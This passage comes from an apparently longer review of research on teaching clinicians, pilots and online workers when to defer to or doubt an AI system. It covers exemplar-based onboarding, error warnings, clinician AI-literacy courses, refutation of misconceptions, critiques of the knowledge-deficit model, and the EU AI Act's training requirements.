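Researchers have also tried to teach people the error boundary through carefully chosen examples. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) starts from a theory of how people learn when to rely on AI. In this theory, a person has a general habit, such as following the software whenever they feel unsure. After an example teaches them to do something else, they apply the lesson to cases that seem similar and keep the habit everywhere else.

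If *r* is 1 when the person leaves a decision to the AI and 0 when they make it themselves, then

final answer = the AI's answer if *r* = 1, or the person's own answer if *r* = 0.

Teaching aims to change *r* where the person's habit leads to errors. An algorithm searches past cases for the example that would prevent the most errors if the person applied its lesson to similar cases, then repeats the search for the next most useful example. If people learn as the theory assumes, and all the cases covered by a lesson call for the same choice, the chosen examples achieve at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of the improvement that the best set of the same size would.

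Mozannar and colleagues tested the method with 150 online workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. A simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty of them studied nine examples. For each, they answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, looked at two contrasting cases and wrote a rule about when to use the AI.

Half of these workers wrote accurate rules. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good at questions about musicians. When another 50 workers learned from examples chosen by a different method, only 14 wrote accurate rules.

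Overall, teaching made almost no difference. The taught workers scored 58.2 out of 100, compared with 57.6 for an untaught group. The taught workers were at somewhat of a disadvantage, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Taught workers who wrote accurate rules averaged 62.8, while those who didn't averaged 53.5. Some of that gap may exist because careful workers both write better rules and answer questions better. Even the workers with accurate rules did not always follow them, much as some 737 pilots in the simulator could not apply what they knew.

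*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) takes the idea further by starting from people's actual habits. The researchers first recorded how 25 people worked, both alone and with an AI, and then searched for groups of cases in which their habits caused errors. For each group, they calculated

gain = errors under the old habit − errors under the new rule.

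If a nurse's habit leads to 20 errors among 50 transplant patients and a new rule would lead to 10, teaching the rule would prevent 10 errors. That lesson would come before one that prevents five errors among 1,000 other patients.

A language model then described each group in words. To make each description more precise, the researchers gave the model cases that the description wrongly included or left out. One description changed from highways at night to clear, uncongested highways at night.

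The researchers tested the lessons with online workers on two tasks, looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Everyone who used the AI received a card with basic facts about it, including its accuracy on different kinds of cases. Some also received lessons, and during the task some saw recommendations about when to use the AI.

| Percentage of correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
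|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI and recommendations | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Person with AI and recommendations, after lessons | 79.9 | 73.7 |

Lessons significantly improved accuracy on traffic lights, to 82.6 percent. A simpler course, which gave feedback on examples chosen by another algorithm but did not describe the groups, led to 80.4 percent accuracy, which was not significantly better than no lessons. But the difference between the two courses could also be due to chance, so some of the benefit may have come from practice with feedback alone.

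The lessons did not help with exam questions. The AI was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, and its explanations often indicated that it could not determine the answer, so people already had a useful signal of when to doubt it.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, warned people about an AI's errors during the task instead of in a course. They recruited 225 online workers to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw answers from a simulated AI, and some also saw warnings about the kinds of cases it often got wrong. A typical warning gave the AI's accuracy for that kind of case or named two categories it confused.

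The warnings helped most with two similar woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers identified these birds less accurately than people without AI. Those who also saw warnings did about as well as the group without AI. People could tell the birds apart, but they needed a reason not to follow the AI.

With the hotel reviews, however, people found it hard to tell which ones were fake, and warnings did not significantly improve their accuracy on the reviews that carried them. The AI was right about only 20 percent of one group of reviews. Because the only choices were real and fake, people could have been right about 80 percent of that group by choosing the opposite of what the AI suggested, but most evidently did not realize this. A warning to a clinician may likewise need to include a next step, such as ordering a test or calling a specialist.

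Across all the cases, people with AI and warnings did significantly better at identifying birds and fake reviews than people without AI, but not significantly better than people with AI and no warnings. The warnings had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the improvement with the woodpeckers.

These three experiments suggest that teaching people an error boundary can help, but none tested professionals or checked what people remembered later. Two also used simulated AI with much tidier errors than a clinical model makes. A developer can only teach the weaknesses that testing has revealed, and an update to the model may make the lessons wrong.

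### Longer courses for clinicians

Longer courses have produced larger gains, mostly on tests of knowledge and attitudes. *Empowering nursing students during AI era* describes a ten-session course for 1,000 students at Sohag University in Egypt. A month after it ended, their average knowledge score had risen from 15.0 to 30.3 out of 32, and their acceptance of AI from 67 to 122 out of 136.

Testing the students a month after the course is a strength, since the radiologists and online workers took their tests during or soon after teaching. But the researchers did not also test the students at the end of the course, so they could not measure forgetting. There was no comparison group either, so other classes or the students' own use of AI could have contributed to the results. A very high acceptance score is also not necessarily a good result, because questions about whether AI is useful and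 easy to use do not measure whether a nurse would reject a wrong recommendation.

Other courses have relied on self-assessment. In *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students*, 139 students' average rating of their own AI literacy rose from 3.57 to 4.23. Such ratings can rise without much learning. For example, a three-and-a-half-minute video convinced many emergency clinicians that they understood deep learning.

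*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* tested practising general practitioners and internists on clinical decisions in written cases. They scored higher after a course when they also had AI to help them. No group used AI without the course, so the improvement could have come from the AI alone. The researchers thought doctors would be unwilling to sit the long tests repeatedly without any teaching. A hospital could avoid this problem by giving the comparison group the same course after the final test.

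Randomised trials with AI-trained physicians do not answer the question either, because they did not include untrained ones. One is the test of flawed advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes another, a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group received a "nudge" that combined the model's general accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, according to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences.

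In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, too, all 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations before the exercise, so their results do not show whether the lecture helped.

The simulated flights to Hamburg suggest that telling pilots about a system's limits is not enough. The pilots might have learned more from practising a diversion in which the system's recommendation was wrong.

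### Naming the misconception

Most of these programmes present correct information and leave learners to notice where it conflicts with what they believe. In refutation, by contrast, the teacher states a common misconception, says that it is wrong, and explains what is true and why.

For example, a TREWS tutorial could tell nurses that the system uses many measurements to estimate risk. A nurse who believes in fixed thresholds could accept this and imagine many thresholds. A refutation would read: "You may think an alert appears whenever a measurement crosses a set limit. It does not. The system combines the measurements, so a patient can have abnormal values without causing an alert, and the absence of an alert does not make those values safe." The last sentence matters most because it connects the mistake to a decision about a patient.

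Hospitals would need to choose which beliefs to correct, since correcting a harmless belief about how the software works may achieve little. The belief that a locked system learns from each dismissed alert is a better target, because it can affect which alerts a nurse trusts. A teacher also has to check that each correction is true of the software version in use. Nurses taught that their software never learns would be wrong if the hospital installed an adaptive system.

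None of the trials described here tested the effect of refuting a specific belief about AI among clinicians or pilots. The reflective tutorial for Dutch radiologists came fairly close, because it asked what they expected and corrected wrong answers, but it did not start from misconceptions that researchers had already found among radiologists. The traffic-light experiment started from people's measured errors, but it corrected their habits without examining the beliefs behind them.

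Bowers and colleagues found that people without AI experience sometimes wrongly assumed that all machine-learning systems learn while in use, while people with AI experience wrongly applied what they knew of other systems to software that worked differently. Among participants who had read the document or practised, those with AI experience averaged 1.45 on the three-question quiz, compared with 2.11 for those without. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to exempt experts from onboarding. Bowers and colleagues recommend that training address both kinds of misconception, although they did not test such training.

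### Is mistrust just missing knowledge?

A more basic objection is that these programmes start from a wrong idea of why people distrust technology, which scholars of public attitudes to science call the deficit model. According to this model, people are hesitant because they lack knowledge, so more information should make them more accepting. Mingels and colleagues apply the criticism to their own earlier study, which assumed that more and better information would lead clinicians to use AI safely and appropriately.

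They argue that trust also depends on whether a system seems relevant, fits existing practices and has institutional support. Professions also differ in what information they find useful. A developer may want to explain a model's accuracy statistics, while a physician wants to know what to do with a high score. If the physician ignores a presentation about statistics, the presenter may mistake this for ignorance or resistance, when the physician had no use for the information at the bedside.

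Some objections to AI, such as the worries about privacy and accountability in EASA's survey, are not about how it works. A tutorial on neural networks would not settle these worries and might give the impression that the employer had misunderstood them.

Defenders of training can reply that knowledge gaps are real and measurable, and that training can narrow them. The Dutch radiologists answered about half of the quiz questions correctly before onboarding and more than three quarters afterwards. Support from an institution is also no substitute for a radiologist knowing which nodules the software tends to miss.

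*Artificial intelligence in nursing*, a systematic review, includes a survey of 349 Saudi nurses, teachers and students in which people who scored higher on a knowledge test tended to have more favourable attitudes to AI (*r* = 0.451). Knowledge accounted statistically for about 20 percent of the variation in attitudes. This does not show that knowledge caused the attitudes, since people who already like AI may read more about it.

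The Dutch trial is better evidence on this point because it measured the same people before and after teaching. Their knowledge rose substantially, but their trust did not change significantly, and some later lost trust when they saw explanations. This is evidence against the idea that people who know more necessarily trust more, but it is a reason not to teach them only if the purpose of teaching is to increase trust.

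Much of the disagreement is therefore about the goal of training. The critics are right that information alone may not persuade hospital staff to accept a system, and that staff may have good reasons to refuse it. But a hospital that wants staff to recognise the system's errors has to teach them something, and a well-taught nurse may trust the system less in some cases. A course could therefore help staff recognise errors without making them more willing to accept the system.

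### What the law requires employers to teach

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 February 2025, requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to do what they can to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. They must consider their staff's knowledge, experience and training, and the context in which the systems will be used. The Act defines AI literacy broadly, as the skills and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

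In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that the Commission and member states encourage AI literacy. The proposal kept Article 26's separate requirement that the people overseeing high-risk systems be trained. In a hospital, that requirement is more closely tied to patient safety because it covers the people who must decide whether to follow a particular system.

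Neither article specifies what the training must cover. An employer could offer either a general online course on AI, which would be cheap and easy to document, or onboarding for each system, which would need updating whenever the system changed. The experiments with traffic lights and woodpeckers support system-specific onboarding, since participants benefited from learning about a particular system's errors.

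Aviation already has a framework for such teaching, because pilots train for each type of aircraft they fly. The AI Act largely leaves AI in aircraft to aviation law, so EASA's work matters more for pilots than the Act's Article 4. In August 2025 EASA held a training session on its AI Roadmap for aviation authorities from Europe, Asia Pacific and Latin America. That may help regulators prepare for AI, but pilots will still need to practise with the particular system on board, including in situations where its advice is wrong.
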